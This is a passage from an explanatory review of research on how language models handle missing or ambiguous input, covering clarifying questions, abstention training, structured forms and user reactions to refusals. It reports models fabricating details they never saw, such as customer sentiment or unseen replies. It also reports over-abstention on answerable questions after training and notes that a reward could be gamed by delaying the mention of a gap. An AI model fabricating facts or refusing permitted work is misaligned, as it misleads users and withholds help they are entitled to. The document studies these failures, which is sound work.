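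A police department could find out what happens to the placeholders by comparing the first draft with the report the officer files. Axon now lets departments keep the first draft, but the setting is off by default. The program also prompts officers for missing details before it writes, with suggestions based on the transcript. Officers can skip this step, but each detail they provide should mean one fewer gap to mark in the draft.

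### Gaps that only the recipient can fill

Sometimes the user doesn't have the missing fact either. When a patient writes to a clinic about feeling weak, the doctor may not know where the weakness is or how long it has lasted. The draft reply then needs to include a question for the patient, because the doctor couldn't fill in a placeholder.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared replies drafted by language models with replies by clinicians. Three small open models, used without any adaptation to the task, tended to answer where a clinician would first have asked for more information. Their drafts included questions about symptoms in 2% of cases and about medication in 5%, compared with 36% and 30% for clinicians. The models gave an assessment in 89% of drafts and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians.

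The clinicians' figures are averages over quite different conditions. Some of the data came from paid experts who had ample time and filled in a form with a separate box for each kind of content, including questions. Only about 5% of the replies that clinicians had actually sent to patients included questions about symptoms. Those clinicians were busier, and some may have asked by phone, but the experts probably also asked more often because the form had a box for questions. Listing the same kinds of content in a prompt had a similar effect on the models, raising the share of drafts with symptom questions from 2% to 26%.

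The best drafts would have saved clinicians an estimated 25–26% of their edits, compared with 24% for another clinician's reply used as a draft. Much of what a draft lacks is therefore the individual doctor's judgement, which the assistant can't get from the patient's message.

### Stated assumptions in research reports

A stated assumption is easier to check above a short letter than in a research report, which may run to many pages. Wen and colleagues used their logs of researchers' questions to build a test called UNDERSPEC-DR. It removes the scope, technical terms or preferences from questions in three existing benchmarks, then grades the agent's report against the complete question.

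On one benchmark, removing all the details at once cut the share of the user's needs that the report covered from 0.79 to 0.29 for an agent called DR Tulu, and from 0.61 to 0.22 for GPT-5.4 with search tools. Removing only the scope or a technical term also lowered coverage substantially in most cases, while removing a preference usually had little effect. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, hardly changed when all the details were removed. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant.

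One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

On the same benchmark with all the details removed, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 18% of its runs, stated an assumption in 8% and did not acknowledge the gap in 74%. A third agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, did not acknowledge it in 93%.

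Surprisingly, in three of the four conditions (scope removed, term removed, preference removed, or all three removed), runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more coverage than runs in which it noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed serious gaps but overlooked mild ones, which they could fill correctly by luck or common sense.

Invented numbers show how this could produce the whole effect. Suppose half the questions have a mild gap that lowers the score by 10 points and half have a serious gap that lowers it by 40, whatever the agent does. The agent notices 10% of the mild gaps and 50% of the serious ones, and states an assumption each time. Its average loss is then

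- (0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 40) / 0.6 = 35 points with a stated assumption;
- (0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 40) / 1.4 ≈ 21 points without one.

Stating an assumption looks harmful here even though it has no effect. To measure its real effect, a researcher would have to give agents the same incomplete questions and randomly assign them either to state their assumptions or to leave them unstated.

The coverage score also doesn't account for any correction the user might make. In another example, the researchers replaced the name of a fungus that traps worms with "a fungus". The agent explained that it would interpret "trapping nets" in two ways, one of which involved mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But a user who read that explanation at the top of the report, rather than on page nine, could stop and add the name before reading further.

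### Material that covers part of the question

Users often supply only some of the material needed, so the system should fully answer the parts of the question that the material supports and mark what is missing for the rest. A student might ask an admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, when the assistant's reference material covers only the first two. This material would count as insufficient under a rating of the whole context, like the one by Joren and colleagues, although it supports two of the three answers.

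For a small pilot in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote five three-part questions and scored each part separately. He paired every question with six sets of reference material that covered one, two or all three parts, and ran the resulting 30 cases five times each on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Many cases contained a trap, a tempting conclusion that the material didn't support. In one, the trap was to conclude that "Healthcare is free for all of you" from material which said that a visa holder must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment covers.

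A second model judged the answers under strict rules. Hedged claims still counted, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counted as a claim about X. Kirichenko and colleagues would count many such answers as abstention. Mohammadi's rule is better for drafts, because a user may well copy the claim and drop the hedge.

Given the reference material but no instruction on how to use it, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence of instruction and a follow-up, telling the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover. Claude's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. The side effect was small. Llama now withheld 7% of the answers that the material did support, and Claude withheld none.

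The remaining error was overstating the source. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "No". Similarly, if the user's notes say that Maria was "usually on time", a draft may call her "always punctual", and a user who remembers writing something about punctuality will probably not notice the change. A placeholder wouldn't help because no information is missing, so the assistant has to keep the word "usually".

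This error is also hard to count. In a first check, Mohammadi's own labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts. Once he had added a category for correct answers with an extra claim, they matched on only 18 of 30, and some of the mistakes were his own. Replacing the judge, at first Claude Haiku 4.5, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 then changed several results:

| Result | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
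|---|---|---|
| Parts handled correctly without the instruction, Claude | 54% | 30% |
| Parts handled correctly without the instruction, Llama | 44% | 32% |
| Covered parts with an extra claim despite the instruction, Claude | 2% | 17% |
| Covered parts with an extra claim despite the instruction, Llama | 8% | 19% |

Claude did better than Llama by 10 percentage points when Haiku was the judge, but the two were indistinguishable when Sonnet was. Haiku may have favored Claude because it was judging its own answers, but it was also more lenient than Sonnet towards Llama, so Mohammadi can't tell whether the difference came from self-preference or general leniency. The benefit of the instruction is much more certain, since even with Sonnet as judge, unsupported claims fell from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

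Thirty cases by one author is a small sample. A standard automatic check wouldn't have helped him, because RAGAS, which measures how much of an answer the source supports, counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. A developer who optimised for that score would train the assistant to stop saying when it lacks information.

### Forms with no room for "unknown"

An assistant can write "I don't know" anywhere in a letter, but a form may have no place for it. Much business software uses language models to fill in forms, usually in a format called JSON, which pairs each field's name with a value. A field may accept any text, or only values from a fixed list such as "positive", "mixed" and "negative".

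Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured what this does to a question that nobody could answer. He showed 13 models a social media post with, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in one of three formats:

- a few sentences of prose;
- a form in which every field accepted an escape value, either "insufficient_evidence" or an empty entry;
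- a form with required fields and no escape value.

The models had not seen the replies, so any description of them was a fabrication. The table gives the share of trials with a fabrication, with most shares based on 40 trials.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (broke the format in 39 of 53 trials) |
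| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (broke the format in all 40) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it almost always stated that it had no replies to work from. When it had to fill in required fields, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes. The post and the question were the same in both cases, so the change must have come from the form's lack of an escape value, an option for marking the input as missing. Adding one eliminated the problem for GPT-5.5.

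The escape value did little for the open models. Gemma 4 26B used it in some trials, but the other eight fabricated in at least 92% of trials, and a few did so more often than in prose. To rule out that they had misread the format, Usman ran five of them with constrained decoding, in which the software lets the model choose only words that fit the form. The escape value was always a permitted choice. In 203 trials, the models never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, often after describing in detail replies they hadn't seen.

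Usman concludes that these models avoid the escape value when using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that filled-in forms in their training data rarely contain one. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but a developer has the same problem either way.

Instructions didn't reliably prevent fabrication. In prose, telling the models not to infer sentiment cut fabrication from 39% to 4%, much as Mohammadi's instruction had done. With required fields, the same instruction had no effect on four of six models, including GPT-5.5, which still fabricated every time. Phi-4, an open model, left every field empty, which cut its fabrication from 100% to 0%, and Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials, but a change from 100% to 0%, or no change at all, is still clear. A company that tested its instruction in a chat window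 and then switched to forms could lose the protection without noticing.

Haiku and Opus avoided most fabrication by breaking the format. Haiku wrote a paragraph explaining why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. A person would find this helpful, but a program that expects JSON will probably report an error, and no one may ever see the explanation.

### A form for a call that nobody transcribed

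Usman's other test used support tickets. Each ticket gave the length of the call, its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but the conversation was replaced with "call audio not transcribed". The form had fields for the customer's sentiment, their main complaints and a typical quote. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in all 20 trials with required fields, but in none of the 20 in prose and none with the escape value. The table shows a badly designed form of this kind, with example entries.

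| Field | What it accepts | What the model enters |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated" | "frustrated" |
| Main complaints | At least one | "Repeated contacts without a solution" |
| Typical quote | Any text, required | "No quote available" |

How often GPT-5.5 fabricated an entry depended on the field. It invented a sentiment in all 20 trials, apparently from the high priority and the three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 trials and a quote in none, because it could write in a text field that there was no quote. But a dashboard might display "No quote available" as the customer's own words.

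The invented sentiment does more damage because readers can't spot it once it is counted in the statistics. Suppose a company transcribed 70 of its 100 calls, and the customer was frustrated in 14 of those 70, or 20%. If the model enters "frustrated" for the 30 calls without transcripts, the company will report a rate of 44%.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the customer in any format, although Sonnet had described the unseen replies in 90% of its trials with the other form. A good result on one form is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned valid JSON in its own structure, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Given the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

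A developer can build Opus's solution into the form from the start:

| Field | What it accepts | What the model should enter |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "full", "partial" or "none" | "none" |
| Reason for any gap | "not transcribed", "audio unclear", "customer did not say" or "no gap" | "not transcribed" |
| Customer sentiment | "satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated" or "insufficient evidence" | "insufficient evidence" |
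| Main complaints | A list, which may be empty, or "insufficient evidence" | "insufficient evidence" |
| Typical quote | Text copied from the transcript, or an empty entry | Empty |

"Neutral" can't also be the escape value, because it describes a calm customer rather than one whose mood is unknown. Similarly, an empty list of complaints should mean that the customer had none. The fixed list of reasons lets the software respond to missing information, for instance by sending every ticket marked "not transcribed" back for transcription. The evidence field comes first because a model fills in a form from top to bottom, and once it has written "none", it may be less likely to enter "frustrated" further down. Usman didn't test the order of the fields, so a developer should try both orders.

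Even this form would probably fail with most of the open models he tested, because they would not use the escape values. But the software can detect that the transcript is missing, so it can fill in the right-hand column itself without sending the ticket to the model.

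## Training and instructing a model to hold back

To get a model to act on the gaps it notices, a developer can train it, instruct it, or both.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries. Of these, 575 were ambiguous. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has different answers in the US and the UK. The models answered each question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous.

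When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models correctly labelled 55–80% of the ambiguous ones. When answering the same questions, seven models gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time. Adding Wikipedia passages on the topic made most models ask for clarification even less often. GPT-4o's rate fell from 0.5% to zero, even though a passage about a television series, for example, can't show which country the user lives in.

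The paper's title slightly overstates the models' ability. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. Each model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have bothered most users whose questions were clear.

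The models are also old. The newest from OpenAI was GPT-4.1, and the two Claude models appear as version 3.5 in most of the paper but as 4.5 in one table. The test prompt asked for an answer, which probably also made the models less likely to ask questions.

Better evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, so a researcher can check whether the working mentions missing information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that leave out a necessary fact. In one, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The problem asks how many slices are left, which can't be worked out without knowing how many the pizza had.

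The models tested abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4% of questions with missing information. The lowest figure came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open model, although the paper calls the models it tested frontier models. That model mentioned the missing information in its reasoning on 45.3% of the questions, so it answered more than half of the questions where it had mentioned the gap. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking mentioned the gap on 52.9% of the questions and abstained on 21.1%.

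### Why preference ratings may reward a guess

Companies train chat models partly on human preferences. Typically, a rater reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the preferred ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this favours guessing. Suppose a rater is choosing between a finished letter about Maria and the question "What did she do especially well?" The letter looks more helpful, and a rater who has never met Maria can't tell that the award it mentions is invented. The question becomes useful only once the user answers it, and the rater never sees that answer.

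*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a similar fault in preference data called "confidence bias", in which raters prefer a fluent wrong answer. Ratings with this bias would create the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in tests that give no credit for "I don't know". This is a plausible explanation for what Su and Cardie observed, but neither paper examined the ratings that OpenAI or Anthropic use.

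Zhang and colleagues propose rating a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. Simulated users who meant different things by the original question each reply to the clarifying question, and the model then answers each of them. The preferred initial response, whether a clarifying question or a direct answer, is the one that leads to the right answer for the most users. Suppose 60% of the people who ask who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* mean the 2016 film. A direct answer about that film satisfies 60% of them, so a clarifying question that leads to the right answer for 90% is better. If the two tie, as when everyone means the same thing, the direct answer is preferred.

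Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 4–5% higher when trained this way than when trained on ordinary ratings, measured by how well their answers matched what each user wanted. They were also about 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask.

Rating the whole exchange on user satisfaction alone, however, could train an assistant to ask questions that reassure users without improving the letter. The 180 participants in *Is That Clear?* liked being asked questions, but they also spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. The reward should also depend on whether the final text agrees with the facts the user supplied.

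### Training a model to judge before it solves

An early method dealt with missing knowledge rather than missing input. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer a set of training questions. They then trained it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. They reasoned that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess because its training data contains no examples of doubt. The results were mostly positive but uneven. On unfamiliar topics in one dataset, the method clearly improved how well a 13-billion-parameter model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but a 7-billion-parameter model did better with ordinary training.

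That kind of sorting wouldn't work for Maria's letter, since training on general knowledge questions can't teach a model whether a particular user has described her job. Gu and colleagues instead trained models to examine the request itself, with a two-stage method they call Judge-Then-Solve.

In the first stage, the model imitates 1,091 worked examples. Each example lists what the question supplies and what it asks for, checks whether anything necessary is missing, and then labels the question "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the label is "unanswerable", the reasoning stops there and the reply explains what is missing, which in the pizza question is the total number of slices.

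The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Here the model wrote eight responses to each question, and GPT-4o judged whether they abstained and whether the answers were right. A response earned one point for following the format and another for acting on its own verdict. If it did both, it also received a score for the outcome:

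| Question | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | 1 | Not possible | 0 |
| Information complete | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A final adjustment of at most 0.1 points applied only to failures. It favoured shorter responses when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it should have solved the problem.

These scores imply a threshold, much like the costs of drafting and asking. Let s be the chance that information is missing, and r the chance that the model answers correctly if nothing is. Abstaining earns s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 on average, and answering earns r(1 − s). Abstaining is therefore better when

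s > (1 + r)/(2 + r).

With r at 0.9, the model should abstain only if it is at least 66% sure that something is missing. That threshold may suit maths problems, but it is too high for a letter that someone will sign. If answering without the necessary information lost three points instead of earning zero, the threshold would fall to (1 + r)/(5 + r), or about 32%.

The table compares the finished method with the untrained models, with an instruction alone, and with reinforcement learning that used only the outcome score. All figures are percentages.

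| Method | Abstained when information was missing (DeepSeek / Qwen) | Correct on complete questions (DeepSeek / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6 / 21.1 | 91.8 / 97.5 |
| Instruction alone | 52.7 / 65.8 | 89.1 / 94.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 52.7 / 63.6 | 90.3 / 96.1 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5 / 72.4 | 86.8 / 93.4 |

After the full training, both models abstained in more than 99% of the cases where they had detected a gap. Most of the remaining failures came from undetected gaps. Qwen still missed 27% of the gaps, and making it act on its verdict couldn't help with those.

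The training also made the models decline 5 to 8% of the questions they could have answered, compared with none before. The loss of correct answers may be larger than the table shows. An intermediate version of Qwen answered 76.8% of the complete questions but is listed as 89.0% correct, which is possible only if the score leaves out the questions it declined. If the final models were scored the same way, DeepSeek correctly answered about 80% of all complete questions and Qwen about 88%.

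That intermediate version of Qwen had completed only the first stage, where imitating examples of abstention taught it to decline nearly a quarter of the questions it could have answered. The second stage penalized unnecessary abstention, which corrected most of this. A developer who trains on examples alone will probably see a similar problem, particularly if few of the examples show the model fulfilling a complete request.

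The team trained each version once, mostly on mathematical questions, although the tests also covered history, science and medicine. None of the tasks involved producing a piece of writing.

### Rewarding useful questions

Judge-Then-Solve rewards a model for stopping, but a user who wants a letter needs the assistant to find out what is missing. CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues used on conversations about financial documents, trains a model to ask for the missing information. It adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer.

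One reward is 0.3 times the team's score for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. A rise from 0.2 to 0.8 earns about 0.42 points. A fixed copy of the model calculates the probabilities. When the researchers used the model being trained instead, it asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous requests by the end of training, probably because the standard for a useful reply kept changing as the model learned.

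The other reward concerns the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, but gains nothing for not asking about one. Without that last rule, a model could collect points on most requests by never asking.

The table shows what each reward contributed for a model with 7 billion parameters. The answer score is again word overlap with the right answer.

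| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Only the reward for useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Only the reward for deciding when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The reward for deciding whether to ask made the model ask much more often, and the reward for useful replies improved its questions. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", and the table in the document has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that was prompted but not trained asked "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure.

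Only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, so asking about 26% of the clear ones produces many unnecessary questions. In every 100 requests, the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, making roughly 60% of its questions unnecessary. Clear requests probably outnumber ambiguous ones in most everyday use too, so a developer may want a larger penalty for asking about clear requests. The model asked less often on unfamiliar material, requesting clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general knowledge tests.

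CIGAsk also requires a label marking each training request as clear or ambiguous. To train a model for letters like Maria's, a developer could write a fact sheet about an imaginary employee, give the model only part of it, and reward questions that recover the missing facts. The simulated user should sometimes reply "I don't know", unlike the one Li and colleagues used in training, which always cooperated.

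### Rewarding shorter reasoning

A reasoning model that has identified missing information often keeps reasoning, and may end up making an assumption to fill the gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people. In data from 83 participants, people took about as long on questions without a definite answer as on questions with one. Reasoning models tended to write more when the question had no definite answer, although they had usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

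The team designed a reward that discourages the rest. If the working has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention that something is missing, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and eventually abstains. If it goes on to sentence 40, it earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its score by delaying the first mention of the gap, but the researchers found no sign that theirs had learned this trick.

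Training four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, raised the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section, or by 14.7% according to its abstract. Their reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A plain length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points, presumably because it also cut short useful reasoning on hard problems.

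The experiment gives only weak support for the title's suggestion that brevity caused the better abstention. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, and it reduced accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points. Abstention may have improved mainly because all the rewards gave credit for abstaining at the right time. The clearer benefit of the new reward is that the user gets the same refusal sooner.

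Both before and after training, the models had instructions to stop and abstain if information was missing, so the gains from training went beyond what an instruction could achieve.

### Whether different reasons for abstaining share a mechanism

Training a model to abstain less often when its input is incomplete could also affect how it handles harmful requests. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a connection inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one detail. For example, removing the year from "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" made the question ambiguous. Other pairs replaced a real novel with an invented one, or a harmless request with a harmful one. For each of these three reasons to abstain, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activity over 64 pairs.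 This gave a direction they could add to the activity or subtract from it.

Adding the direction for ambiguity made the model more likely to hold back. The model had confidently answered "1940" to the question "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", but with the direction added, its response was a question about which bill the user meant.

The three directions overlapped only slightly. Their cosine similarity was 0.16 for ambiguity and lack of knowledge, 0.19 for lack of knowledge and safety, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. Similarities between random directions in this model were within about 0.02 of zero, so even the smallest overlap is probably real. The model seems to represent the three reasons mostly separately, with a small shared part.

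Son and colleagues found a much higher similarity, 0.70 to 0.79, between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. The two studies used different models and prompts. Itai and colleagues also compared directions from different layers of the model, choosing the layer where each direction worked best, which could lower the similarity. It is still unclear how much these two kinds of refusal have in common.

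Even a small overlap had visible effects. Subtracting the safety direction made the model invent an actress for a film character who doesn't exist. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions about invented things, but hardly changed refusals of harmful requests. That is somewhat reassuring for developers who want an assistant to ask fewer needless questions, but Itai and colleagues warn that such changes could still weaken safety refusals. Developers should test both abstention and safety refusals after any training of this kind.

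### What an instruction can achieve

An instruction takes minutes to write, works with closed models and is easy to change. Training requires access to the model's weights, and the runs described above took about 8 hours on eight specialised processors for Judge-Then-Solve and 22 hours for CIGAsk.

An instruction can also be quite effective. Gu and colleagues instructed the models to check first whether they had all the necessary information, to state what was missing if they didn't, and otherwise to answer briefly. This worked as well as plain reinforcement learning at making the models abstain. With the instruction, Qwen detected 72.8% of the gaps, almost the same as the 72.9% it detected after full training. The only added benefit of full training was that Qwen then acted on almost every gap it detected. DeepSeek gained far more from training, detecting 88.7% of the gaps compared with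 56.5% with the instruction. So it makes sense to try an instruction first, and to consider training if the model still misses gaps or fails to act on those it detects.

Other parts of a prompt can override an instruction to hold back. One sentence nearly eliminated unsupported claims in Mohammadi's pilot, but Usman's form with required fields overrode a similar sentence in four of six models. Instructions can also make a model ask too often. Qwen2.5-7B asked constantly when Li and colleagues told it to ask before every answer, and leaving the choice to the model didn't make it selective either. "Ask whenever anything is unclear" can also lead to near-constant asking, because nearly every request leaves something out. An instruction has to specify which gaps matter, and it should also cover when to go ahead.

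### A sample instruction for a drafting assistant

The following instruction is for an assistant that writes letters for users to sign:

> Before writing, list the facts this letter needs and look for them in the conversation and any files you can open. If a missing fact would change most of the letter, ask for it, but ask no more than two questions in one message. Choose the tone and length yourself. If the user can't answer or tells you to go ahead, write the letter and mark each missing fact with a placeholder that describes it. Never invent facts about a person, and don't make the user's claims stronger. If you have everything you need, write the letter without asking.

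Each clause addresses a particular mistake.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| List the facts and check them before writing | A model that has begun the letter tends to finish it, so the check has to come first, as in Judge-Then-Solve |
| Look in the conversation and files | The user shouldn't have to repeat a date that is already in Maria's CV |
| Ask only about facts that would change most of the letter | Without this limit, the assistant could ask about Maria's middle name |
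| No more than two questions in one message | The user can answer in one reply, and the exchange stays short |
| Choose the tone and length | The user can see these choices and change them |
| Use placeholders if the user can't answer | The assistant has a way to continue that involves neither guessing nor asking again |
| Never invent facts or strengthen claims | "Usually on time" should not become "always punctual" in a letter the user has to defend |
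| Write without asking if nothing is missing | The other clauses all encourage caution, and this one limits it |

If a user writes only "Write a reference letter for Maria", the assistant should ask what the letter is for and either how the user knows her or what she did well. Two questions can't cover everything, so the draft will probably still contain a placeholder or two. For the hospital's overnight program, the developer should delete the clause about asking and have the assistant use placeholders instead, because nobody is there to reply.

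The wording will need adjusting for each model. If a model asks too many questions, the last clause may need to move to the top. If it rarely asks any, the prompt may need an example of a good question. That example should be paired with one of a complete request that the assistant answers directly, or the model may learn from the prompt that every request needs a question.

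## Explaining a refusal to the user

The wording of a refusal affects what the user does next. If an assistant answers "Write a reference letter for Maria" with "I can't help with that", the user may give up or switch to a program that invents an award for her. If the assistant names the missing fact instead, the user can often supply it in one line.

There is little research on refusals of this kind. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a workshop paper on classifying refusals, points out that existing taxonomies often cover only what a model should not do and leave out what it cannot do. Some of the evidence below therefore comes from refusals made for other reasons.

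### Wrong answers satisfy users more than refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 adults in the United States 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had prepared the replies, including correct answers and deliberately false ones. One group saw no refusals. The other four groups each saw either two or four, with or without a reason. The refusal without a reason was "I'm unable to answer that question." The version with a reason added that the AI had not found enough relevant information, or that it had found conflicting information.

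After each reply, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Group | Correct answers | Fabricated answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Every group that saw refusals liked correct answers best, then fabricated ones, then refusals. Participants rated the correct answers more accurate, at about 3.9 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 for the fabricated ones. But 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so many of them probably thought a fabricated answer might be right. They still preferred a doubtful answer to none, which supports Zhang, Knox and Choi's suspicion that preference ratings reward guessing.

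When participants saw only two refusals, giving a reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When they saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Repetition may partly explain the difference, because participants who saw two explained refusals read each reason once, while those who saw four read each reason twice. If a repeated reason satisfies participants no more than no reason at all, the average for four refusals would be (1.91 + 1.24)/2, or about 1.57, which would account for roughly two-thirds of the drop from 1.91 to 1.41.

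Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an assistant's occasional refusals make its other answers more credible. Participants who saw refusals did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate, or the AI as more confident in them, than participants who saw none did. The few refusals annoyed people at the time, but the groups did not differ significantly in their overall opinion of the system, which combined ratings such as "helpful" and "trustworthy".

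People who strongly dislike uncertainty were an exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling correct answers from fabricated ones, rating the correct answers only 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 for people who tolerate uncertainty well. An assistant that guessed more often to please them would give fabricated answers to the users least likely to notice.

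The experiment is only a rough guide to how users would rate refusals caused by missing input. Its questions all had known answers, so each refusal was an over-abstention that participants had good reason to dislike. The explanations were one clause long and did not specify what the participant should supply. Supplying more would have changed nothing, because the researchers had prepared every reply in advance. Participants also didn't have to act on the answers. A manager who has just had to withdraw a letter because of an invented award might rate "I have no information about Maria's work" much higher than 1.91.

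### Reasons, alternatives and partial help

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of refusal. Each of 480 participants saw eight questions with replies that GPT-4o had prepared. The questions looked harmless, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or finding jokes to offend people. Four questions received a full answer, and the other four each received a different kind of refusal. The table shows the estimated average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

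| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| General information without usable details | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Compared with a bare refusal, giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.77 points and perceived transparency by 1.53. Giving general information raised satisfaction more, by 2.04 points. Participants' motives had almost no effect on their ratings.

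The general replies have a serious drawback when input is missing. They were vague by design and did not say that the assistant was withholding anything, yet participants rated them at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason. The equivalent for Maria would be a letter that calls her "a valued member of the team" and never mentions that the assistant had no facts about her. An assistant should provide whatever it can, as these replies did, but also state plainly what is missing.

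The best predictor of participants' satisfaction was whether the reply matched their expectations. This is partly because they rated both at the same time, and someone who dislikes a reply will probably also say they expected something else. But the finding suggests an easy precaution, which is to tell users in advance what the system needs. An app for reference letters could state beside the text box that it needs the letter's purpose and one example of the person's work, so users aren't surprised if it asks for them.

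*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier studies, one on technical limitations and one on policy restrictions. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated "diverting" denials. The study of technical limitations is more relevant to a missing file, because in both cases the user has run into an obstacle, not broken a rule.

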